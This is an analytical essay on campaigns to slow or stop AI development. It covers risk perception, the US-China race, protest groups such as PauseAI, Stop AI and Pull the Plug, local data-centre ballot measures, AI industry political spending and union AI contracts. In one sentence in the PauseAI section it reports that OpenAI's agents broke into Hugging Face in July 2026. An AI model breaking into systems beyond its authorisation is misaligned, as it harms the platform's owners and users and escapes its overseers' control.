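The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran raised a second worry in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A vivid story makes some people worry, others take that worry as evidence, and the growing talk makes the danger seem more plausible. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or foolish. Activists can start this process deliberately, and politicians find it hard to resist.

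One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a campaign group's report and a television programme alarmed parents about cancer. Apple sales fell, and the manufacturer withdrew the chemical from food crops. Kuran and Sunstein thought the public had greatly exaggerated the danger. They wanted to better protect civil servants from sudden public demands and to give citizens easier access to scientific information.

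Politicians made looser versions of this argument in 2026. In January, Sacks warned that too much "pessimism" could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives had called for a slowdown, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails but said "we don't need everybody to panic right now".

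That month's alarm did spread quickly, but it started with people who build the systems and can see things outsiders can't. Sacks suspects their motives, since rules could protect established companies from newer rivals and a slowdown might limit their legal liability. As evidence of a hoax, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But a warning is usually more believable when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. How a belief spreads also doesn't settle whether it is true. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns of this kind can do good. Complacency can spread in much the same way if people in an industry dislike being thought alarmist.

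Unstable opinions are a reason to deliberate. Converse measured people's unprepared answers to interviewers, not their judgements after deliberation. His findings therefore don't justify excluding the public permanently, but someone still has to show that deliberation improves judgement, as the organisers of citizens' panels believe it does. Kuran and Sunstein's argument is more useful as advice against holding a referendum during a scare. It does little to support leaving the pace to elected governments, since they expected elected politicians to give in to the scare.

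Experts have the same trouble with unfamiliar questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116. When Ball debated Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, in a debate Cognitive Revolution carried as *Superintelligence*, the host asked Ball for his probability of doom. Ball said 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Converse described answers like this. Experts still know far more than the public about how AI systems work, which is a good reason to let them present the evidence, but their forecasts are too unsteady to justify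 letting them decide alone.

### What a delay would cost

Ball's argument about the scope of a ban is stronger than his number. He thinks a law broad enough to ban superintelligence would also ban a system that has settled the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade or less, and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human. He expects something like this system by about 2030, without the dangers that Tegmark fears. Sacks goes further and believes that any federal regulation would delay AI's benefits, Fortune reported in May 2026.

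The history of medicines regulation partly supports this worry. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that a 1962 law requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused, but deaths among patients waiting for a drug are a real harm, and those patients are much harder to see than patients harmed by a bad one.

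Neither Ball nor Sacks estimates how much harm a delay to AI would do, but a rough calculation with invented numbers shows what would have to be true for their case to hold. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten. A year's delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would eventually prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

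If the total risk is 0.01%, as Ball said, no delay can do more good than harm, because there isn't enough risk to remove. If it is 10%, the low end of Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough to justify a year's delay. People who disagree about whether delay is worthwhile may therefore value lives in the same way and differ only about how large the danger is, or whether a year of safety research would reduce it.

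Ball also thinks a ban would create a dangerous monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one. He argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. Tegmark answers that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could require companies to convince independent experts that a system won't escape human control or help terrorists make bioweapons, just as drug companies must show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms.

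Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he said had injured over 100,000 American babies. That figure is far too high. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, and very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration held up its approval while she asked for more evidence. The correct history supports his argument better than his own version, since it shows a regulator's delay preventing a disaster.

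Tegmark's licensing scheme answers the objection that nobody can define superintelligence. It doesn't fully answer the objection about monopoly, because the danger may arise while a company is still building the system, and somebody would have to decide who may build it. Ball said he wasn't denying that AI might need something like the Food and Drug Administration, so he and Tegmark are closer on licensing than on a ban.

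### The race with China

American officials' most common objection to slowing AI is that the US would lose to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September 2026, and Johnson called losing the lead a national security threat. In May, Trump had called off an executive order hours before he was due to sign it because he feared it would hinder the American lead, Fortune reported. The year before, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told senators that a comfortable lead in 2020 had begun to "close significantly" by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025).

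The size of the US lead over China matters a great deal, but people who make this argument disagree about it. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks said in June that the country was "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counted. In September, Trump put the lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A six-month pause by the United States alone would use up most or all of the lead Sacks describes, but no more than half of the lead Trump describes.

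"Whoever wins AI, wins" also assumes that the winner stays in control of what it has built. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, replies that neither country wins if it builds something far smarter than itself that it can't control. If he is right about control, the country in the lead would only make the mistake first. His reply won't persuade those who think the systems will stay manageable, so the dispute again depends on how large the risk is.

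The other main reply is that the two countries could slow down together. The China argument is strongest against one country stopping alone. Even Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast and signed the Statement, concedes that a ban by one country would carry real competitive risks. The argument is much weaker against a conditional pause, because Chinese developers would have to stop too. People who use it against such a pause also need to claim that nobody could check whether China was complying.

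The United States and China have taken some steps towards cooperation on AI. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump cites China as the reason to avoid joint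 restraint, but for now he opposes it more openly than Xi does.

But a hotline doesn't let either country inspect the other, and Xi gave nothing up by saying what he did. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Each country might well hold back if it could be sure the other would, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt, but none of these steps provides that assurance. The reply therefore shows only that officials have assumed an agreement to be impossible without demonstrating it. Supporters of a pause still have to explain how inspectors would catch a secret training run.

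American voters don't seem to rank these dangers as their president does. In the poll the Los Angeles Times reports, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

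## The case for a mass campaign to stop or slow AI, and the groups that make it

Most American adults want their government to keep AI under human control, but very few name AI as the issue that matters most to their vote. Advocates of a mass campaign think this gap explains why politicians do so little about the risk. They want to organise the people who already worry about AI until politicians can't ignore them, because they don't expect better research or policy papers to close the gap.

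### Why politicians who accept the risk still do nothing

PauseAI, an international protest group that began in 2023, makes the argument with an imaginary Member of the European Parliament. An expert briefs her on the danger from frontier AI, and she believes it. Acting on it would use up political capital and set her against an industry that her government is courting for investment. None of her constituents has written to her about it, so she goes back to the issues they do write about. A more persuasive expert wouldn't change her decision, but months of letters from voters who would remember the issue at the next election might. PauseAI therefore wants to build a constituency, a body of voters whom politicians can see and count.

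PauseAI cites an example from February 2026, when it held a conference at the European Parliament. It says one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but told it that acting would take public support. PauseAI has described her reply both as saying she could not act without public support and as asking for more of it. Almost any politician might say the second, weaker version to a campaign group.

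The setbacks to policies won by expert lobbying are better evidence for a mass campaign. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says that safety advocates inside government helped to win President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. Neither faced many voters ready to punish them for it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that even the most ingenious policy that could pass within today's political limits would be far too weak.

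PauseAI also argues that a campaign has to exist before the crisis that makes it popular. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest, call such a crisis a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people turn up than a movement has ever had as members. PauseAI had a small one in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning in September, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *Pull the plug*. PauseAI had already said that newcomers were arriving faster than it could absorb them, so it may well have lost many of the 681.

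The argument doesn't hold everywhere. PauseAI concedes that governments agreed earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. It replies that companies and states have far more to gain from AI, which is fair, since human cloning promised nothing like the same profits. China is a harder problem. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty, which would need China's signature, but in mid-2026 it had no organised presence anywhere in Asia. Chinese citizens also can't vote out their leaders, and that threat is what makes letters to politicians work.

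### A ban, a pause or an assembly

The first prominent demand for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, not from protesters. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. According to Morgan (2026), more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk, but the companies carried on as before. In *Alistair's Shortform*, Alistair quoted the letter's demand and suggested winning it with the methods of the British climate movement, such as pickets outside AI offices and walk-outs by researchers.

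The letter also gave PauseAI its name. Joep Meindertsma started the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, two months later (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI wants a treaty that would bar all developers from training more powerful general-purpose AI, and says it never asks one country to stop alone. Its methods are conventional. Volunteers hand out leaflets, march, and email their representatives with a tool that takes under a minute. The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. The group's code of conduct requires everyone involved to obey the law.

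PauseAI says that on less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026 it built a base of thousands of supporters and volunteers, groups in more than 15 countries, and a French branch with over a hundred paying members and its own staff. It was seeking donors when it reported these figures, and warned that its funds would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year just to survive. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large movement within two years. He made that estimate while raising funds, and PauseAI has no earlier growth on that scale to base it on. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs from California, is a separate organisation.

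Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on building superintelligence or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded it in 2024 after falling out with PauseAI over their wish to use civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Stop AI's members have blocked the entrances of AI companies and chained their doors shut. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail in August 2026 for blocking the way into OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that members blocked Anthropic's entrance on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and that police arrested about four people. The two founders are no longer part of the group, which five people now lead together.

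Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco campaign led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began with the mildest request of all, that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same (Financial Express, 2026). Trazzi came to this idea during a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London in 2025. According to Dazed, he was looking for something that would improve the world but that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might agree to within weeks. When asked about a collective pause in a January 2026 interview, Hassabis said, "I think so."

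A promise like that commits a chief executive to nothing until every rival has made it too, so it is easy to win. It would at least remove the excuse that nobody else is willing to stop. But a promise between companies has no inspectors or penalties. By September, when Anthropic had itself proposed a conditional pause, the campaign was asking for more. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) describes marchers who wanted a global treaty to limit what AI systems can do, and who wanted the city to declare a local AI state of emergency. In November Coxon and others outside Anthropic's office called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is a narrower target than frontier AI in general and the one the companies themselves have warned about.

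Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the London group Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Such an assembly could in principle vote to build superintelligence as fast as possible, so the demand is closer to the case for public consent than to a ban, although people who chant "pull the plug" presumably expect a vote to stop or slow AI. Kurir's *AI krade od ljudi* reports that security guards removed an activist supported by the group from a technology event while the activist was asking the audience whether any of them had ever had a vote on AI.

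By October 2026 Pull the Plug had about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. The group uses direct action. That month four activists sneaked into a hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, unfurled a banner and shouted that they hadn't consented to the AI build-out. Staff wrestled them out, and they later posted a video of the protest. Fournes calls this kind of action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

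PauseAI worries most about violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never belonged to either group. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who follows both, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replies that decades of climate activism, which also warned of catastrophe, did not lead to the violence one might expect if such talk reliably radicalised people, and that organising gives angry people something better to do. One case can't settle whether such talk radicalises people, but if members sincerely believe that a few companies may kill everyone, their leaders have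 to keep explaining why that belief doesn't justify violence.

### Lobbyists, funders and a boycott

Some organisations try to slow AI without relying on a mass campaign. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports a claim by the lobbying group ControlAI that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties, including a former minister for AI, support its call for stronger safeguards. This counts against the constituency argument, because these politicians came forward without a mass movement behind them. PauseAI could answer that adding one's name carries little political risk, and that the same politicians would defy their party leaders in a vote only under pressure from voters.

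The Future of Life Institute is the richest of these organisations. In 2021 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens then worth more than $600 million, about a thousand times what PauseAI had spent by mid-2026. The institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, so the best-known grassroots group depends partly on a professional one. PauseAI's volunteers are real, but a few donors could decide whether the campaign survives, which is awkward for people who object to so much control resting with a handful of companies.

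Humans First tries to build a constituency for the campaign from existing groups. Alex McCoy, who heads its work with the left, told Transformer that AI safety advocates can never match the industry's money by persuasion and need allies who can use their power to help. The QuitGPT boycott is only loosely part of the campaign, since it mainly objects to political donations, but some of its members joined a Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

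### Extinction and present harms

McCoy's allies would mostly be people with little interest in superintelligence. Campaigners against AI tend to belong to one of two camps, those who fear extinction or loss of control and those who object to what AI is already doing to jobs, artists, privacy and the places where companies build data centres.

The two camps can march together more easily than they can find a law that serves both. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that the pause Trazzi's group wants would leave existing systems in use and move researchers to narrower applications and safety work. An illustrator whose clients already use an image generator would gain almost nothing from that pause, and paying illustrators for their copied work would do little to keep a future model under control. A halt to new data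 centres comes closest to serving both camps, because it would spare people living near the sites and limit the computing power available for training.

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a broad coalition would be a mistake because existential risk is the least popular cause in it. Leicht expects the coalition to drop that cause when legislators start to bargain, and the experts would then have given up their credibility for laws about something else. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever constituencies have organised by then will shape the result. Both could be right, since the members most worried about extinction might not much want the law a coalition gets passed, but might get no law at all without the coalition.

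Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, points out that climate campaigners disagree about nearly everything except the aim of slowing and reversing global heating. That aim was enough to unite people who sued oil companies, people who blocked roads and people who stood for election. Rogers wonders whether AI campaigners could ever agree on a single aim. One possible answer, proposed in Waging Nonviolence (2025), is to show people that the Hollywood writers' strike and walk-outs by technology workers belong to the same struggle as AI safety.

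Stop AI's members have disagreed over how much to focus on extinction. The group used to carry a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", but in late 2025 a new leader, Matthew Hall, began to widen the message because very frightened people "just kind of shut down". According to Morgan, Kirchner saw this as a retreat. After a quarrel over money, he allegedly struck Hall and then disappeared. The group now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses as well as extinction.

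On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug tried to bring the camps together in a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The organisers didn't ask anyone to agree on why AI was dangerous. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, and others spoke about corporate power. "We do not agree on everything," Fournes told the crowd, adding that the one thing they had in common was wanting AI to slow down. Afterwards people discussed their fears in small groups, where the organisers welcomed polite disagreement.

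PauseAI says that people who had come because of present harms settled on a pause of their own accord in those discussions. Transformer's reporter found a wider range of concerns and demands. Marchers often brought up data centres and water, three picture-book makers feared for their livelihoods, and a musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI rather than a ban. "Slow down" is vague enough to cover all of these views, but that vagueness might become a problem if a minister asks exactly what should slow down.

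In the autumn, the two groups held separate marches in London. People at PauseAI's march on 21 November told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in interviews published by the newspaper Yeni Şafak, that they feared human extinction and wanted a pause. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) reports that at the March Against the Machines on 5 December, which Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion, marchers carried banners demanding a halt to "dirty data centres", and a bookkeeper complained of lost jobs and farmland. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or "Other", but listed no bloc for those worried about extinction.

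### How large the campaign is

Crowd estimates for these protests vary widely, and news reports often leave out who counted. One of the earliest figures, about 20 people outside a British government department in May 2024, comes from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). PauseAI was then protesting in 14 cities at once, by its own count. The latest crowd figure comes from Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

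| Date | Protest | Crowd | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | PauseAI, London | about 20 | ReadWrite |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | a few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | about 300 at the peak | Transformer, estimator unnamed |
| | | 500 over the day, including the assembly | Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
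| | | between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | Transformer's reporter |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | about 400 | Financial Express, estimator unnamed |
| | | over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | dozens | Africanews |
| 19 November 2026 | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | more than 100 | IBTimes UK |
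| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | hundreds | Yeni Şafak |
| | | roughly 1,000 | ETV Bharat, estimator unnamed |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | hundreds | Mills |

Crowds at the London protests have clearly grown, but those in San Francisco haven't grown steadily. A San Francisco march in September drew only dozens of people, while the heads of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown that same month. The march was on a Thursday, which may explain some of the drop from July's Saturday march.

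In April 2026 McCoy told Transformer that conversations about extinction were "not the message" to bring hundreds of people to a protest. That November, a march about extinction in London did bring out hundreds, and it was probably at least as large as the march about jobs, climate and data centres two weeks later. This is a single comparison between marches with different organisers, but it counts against the idea that only present harms can draw a crowd.

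A few people have gone on hunger strike. In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and continued for 30 days. Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, fasted outside DeepMind in London, where Trazzi fainted and stopped on medical advice, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Neither company responded. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. Callender wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users about its product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San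 Francisco HQ*.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that a movement impresses politicians by showing that its members are respectable, united, numerous and committed. The campaign against AI does well on commitment. It also has some respectability, since former researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI now speak at its protests. But it isn't united on what to demand, and it is tiny compared with large protest movements. Police estimated that at least 750,000 people marched through London on 15 February 2003 against the coming invasion of Iraq, and the organisers claimed up to two million. The police figure is about 750 times the highest estimate for any of the AI marches.

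If the higher estimate for November is right, London's AI marches grew from about 20 people to about 1,000 in 30 months, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, by early 2031 a march would match the police estimate for the 2003 protest against the Iraq War, though few movements grow so fast for so long. OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028, almost three years earlier.

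Funding is just as unequal. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports pro-AI candidates in the United States, has reported raising more than $75 million, at least 125 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

Far fewer people march against AI than say they worry about it. The sociologist Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) offers a possible explanation. It studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends among the other volunteers, and more experience of activism, than those who dropped out. If the same is true of AI protests, widespread concern won't produce marchers by itself, and PauseAI is right to spend its time training local organisers. Drawing on other groups' members hasn't produced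 large marches so far. *March Against the Machines* (2026), Extinction Rebellion UK's page on the February march, lists the Together Alliance alongside the organisers. The alliance's members say they represent over 7 million people, but at most a few hundred people came to the march.

These groups have members, demands and sustained activity, so organised opposition to the development of advanced AI exists, and it is growing in London at least. The movement is still small, and far from being the constituency that PauseAI describes. A politician counting voters looks at a single district, and a thousand marchers spread evenly across Britain would come to fewer than two for each of its 650 Members of Parliament. The marchers against the Iraq war came to more than a thousand for each.

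## Opposition to data centres, job losses and creative use

People who object to a planned data centre live close together and vote in the same local elections, which gives them an advantage over PauseAI. Data centres house the computers that companies use to train and run AI, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Residents across the United States have formed groups to fight them, and these groups won nearly every local vote they faced in November 2026. Trade unions, some with far more members than any AI safety group, have gone on strike for limits on how employers use AI. These are the largest organised campaigns connected with AI, but most people in them have more immediate aims than preventing human extinction, and some don't object to AI itself.

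### The ballot measures of November 2026

Many American towns and counties let residents vote on local laws. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved what seems to be the country's first data centre ban passed by public vote, with 86% in favour in the early count, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*. On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 more local measures and favoured limits on data centres in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, a non-partisan reference site on elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

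Other totals in the press come from counting different things. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's figure of 47 measures decided in the whole year, 46 of them in favour of limits. That fits the 41 in November plus six earlier ones, all of which favoured limits. *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a tracker by the research firm Redbud Consulting listed 44 for election day, but Redbud has its own rules about what to include. For 3 November, 41 is the best-supported figure, and *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) confirms that officials have counted all of them.

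Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the winning measures by describing them as bans on construction or halts to all planned projects. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, of which five were full bans and twelve were partial bans. In the other 13 contests, voters rejected proposals that would have helped developers, such as an agreement between the village of Ashville, Ohio, and EdgeConneX.

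The examples below show how much the measures varied. The Ohio figures are unofficial results from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and the other two come from Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*.

| Kind of measure | Place | What voters chose | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
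| Full ban | Hubbard, Ohio | No data centres of any size | 76% |
| Partial ban | Trenton, Ohio | No data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Moratorium | Oxford County, Maine | No permits or building for 180 days | 76% |
| Voter approval | Grove City, Ohio | A citywide vote on each very large project | 54.6% |
| Zoning | Wilmington, Ohio | Reversing the rezoning of more than 500 acres | at least 79% |
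| Review | Sprigg, Ohio | A zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | Perry, Ohio | Developers must post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax | 87% |
| Advice to officials | Morgan County, Illinois | Asking the county to restrict data centres | 88% |

Twenty-five megawatts is roughly what 20,000 American homes use on average. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and voters there also recalled three city commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana in separate votes. Across the country, 77% of votes went against data centres, according to Mother Jones.

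Most of the Ohio bans amended a city's charter, its basic law, so they give residents a kind of binding say that nobody has had over frontier AI. Under Grove City's amendment, residents will also vote on every future development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The Illinois measures only advise officials. Even the binding measures mostly come too late to stop projects that already have permits, and WVXU expects those projects to go ahead largely as planned.

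Citizens' petitions, rather than councils, put more than half of the measures on the ballot. Conserve Ohio did much of the organising in Ohio. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that a Republican, Nick Owens, and a left-leaning independent, Austin Baurichter, founded the group together. It helped ten towns and villages put charter amendments to a vote, and all ten passed. The group is now collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to ban large data centres. Its campaign is sustained and has a clear demand, whether or not its target is AI.

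### Did data centres decide the midterms?

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won offices that Republicans had held. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on building them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted 50% to 45.1% after an advertisement called Husted "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The new governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause in construction, as Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

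A vote for Husted or Brown in Ohio is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about data centres, because politicians of both parties promise to protect people's electricity bills. Husted had introduced a bill meant to protect households from paying for the power that large new users need, and complained that Brown used to support data centres. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject by 417 votes to 3 in September, but Democrats stopped it in the Senate.

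A national swing to the Democrats could also explain these results. The party won both chambers of Congress while voters were angry about prices and corruption. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas and took a Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Hinojosa might well have won without mentioning data centres.

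Exit polls can't separate the two explanations. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and the Cato Institute points out that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi these voters leaned towards the Democrats. But loyal Democrats who had heard their candidates attack data centres for months might give that answer even if the issue hadn't affected their vote.

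A better test would compare precincts next to a proposed data centre with otherwise similar precincts that have none planned nearby. If Democrats gained 8 percentage points in both, the national swing would explain the whole gain. If they gained 12 points next to the proposed sites and 8 elsewhere, data centres could account for the other 4. Researchers could also compare Democrats who campaigned on the issue with those who hardly mentioned it, after allowing for how each district usually votes.

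The ballot measures are easier to interpret because they concerned only data centres. If a town gave Brown 50%, as Ohio did, and 80% of its voters backed a ban, at least 30% must have backed the ban without voting for Brown. Margins like these are hard to explain by a swing to one party. Opposition to data centres is clearly strong in the places that voted, but its effect on who won the larger races is unproven.

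### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of political funds tied to the AI industry spent heavily on the midterms. They work mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. By September it had received $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First wants stricter safeguards. One of its arms had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

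NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports an independent tracker's lower total of $79 million across 68 seats. The comparison of success rates is misleading whichever total is used, because Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

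The networks came closest to a direct contest in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She lost. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose.

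Neither side's spending reliably produced the result it wanted. Leading the Future now has the easier task because it mostly wants Congress not to act. A bill to regulate AI needs 60 votes in the Senate and has to survive a possible presidential veto, so its opponents can defeat it by blocking it at any one stage.

Public First's victories are also poor evidence of organised opposition. It has donors rather than a mass membership, and its best-known donor, Anthropic, builds frontier AI. Voters who elected its candidates may have wanted stricter rules, but they weren't joining a movement to stop the company.

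### Strikes and a lawsuit over creative work

Unions have won some of the most specific limits on AI so far. When about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, pay was their main grievance, but they also wanted rules on AI. The studios had rejected those proposals and offered an annual meeting to discuss technology instead. To end the strike, the studios agreed not to count AI-generated text as a writer's source material, not to require writers to use AI, and to tell writers when any material given to them came from AI. Writers can still use AI if the studio agrees.

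Hollywood's actors, whose union has about 160,000 members, struck for 118 days that year. Their contract requires studios to get an actor's consent, and to pay, before making a digital copy of them. It doesn't forbid wholly artificial performers, but studios that create them must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

The same union's video-game performers then struck for almost eleven months, from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. They feared that a company could record an actor's voice or movements once and generate new performances indefinitely. The new contract requires companies to obtain consent and disclose how they use digital copies, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. The right to suspend consent protects the union's power, because a company that could keep generating an actor's voice would have much less to fear from a strike.

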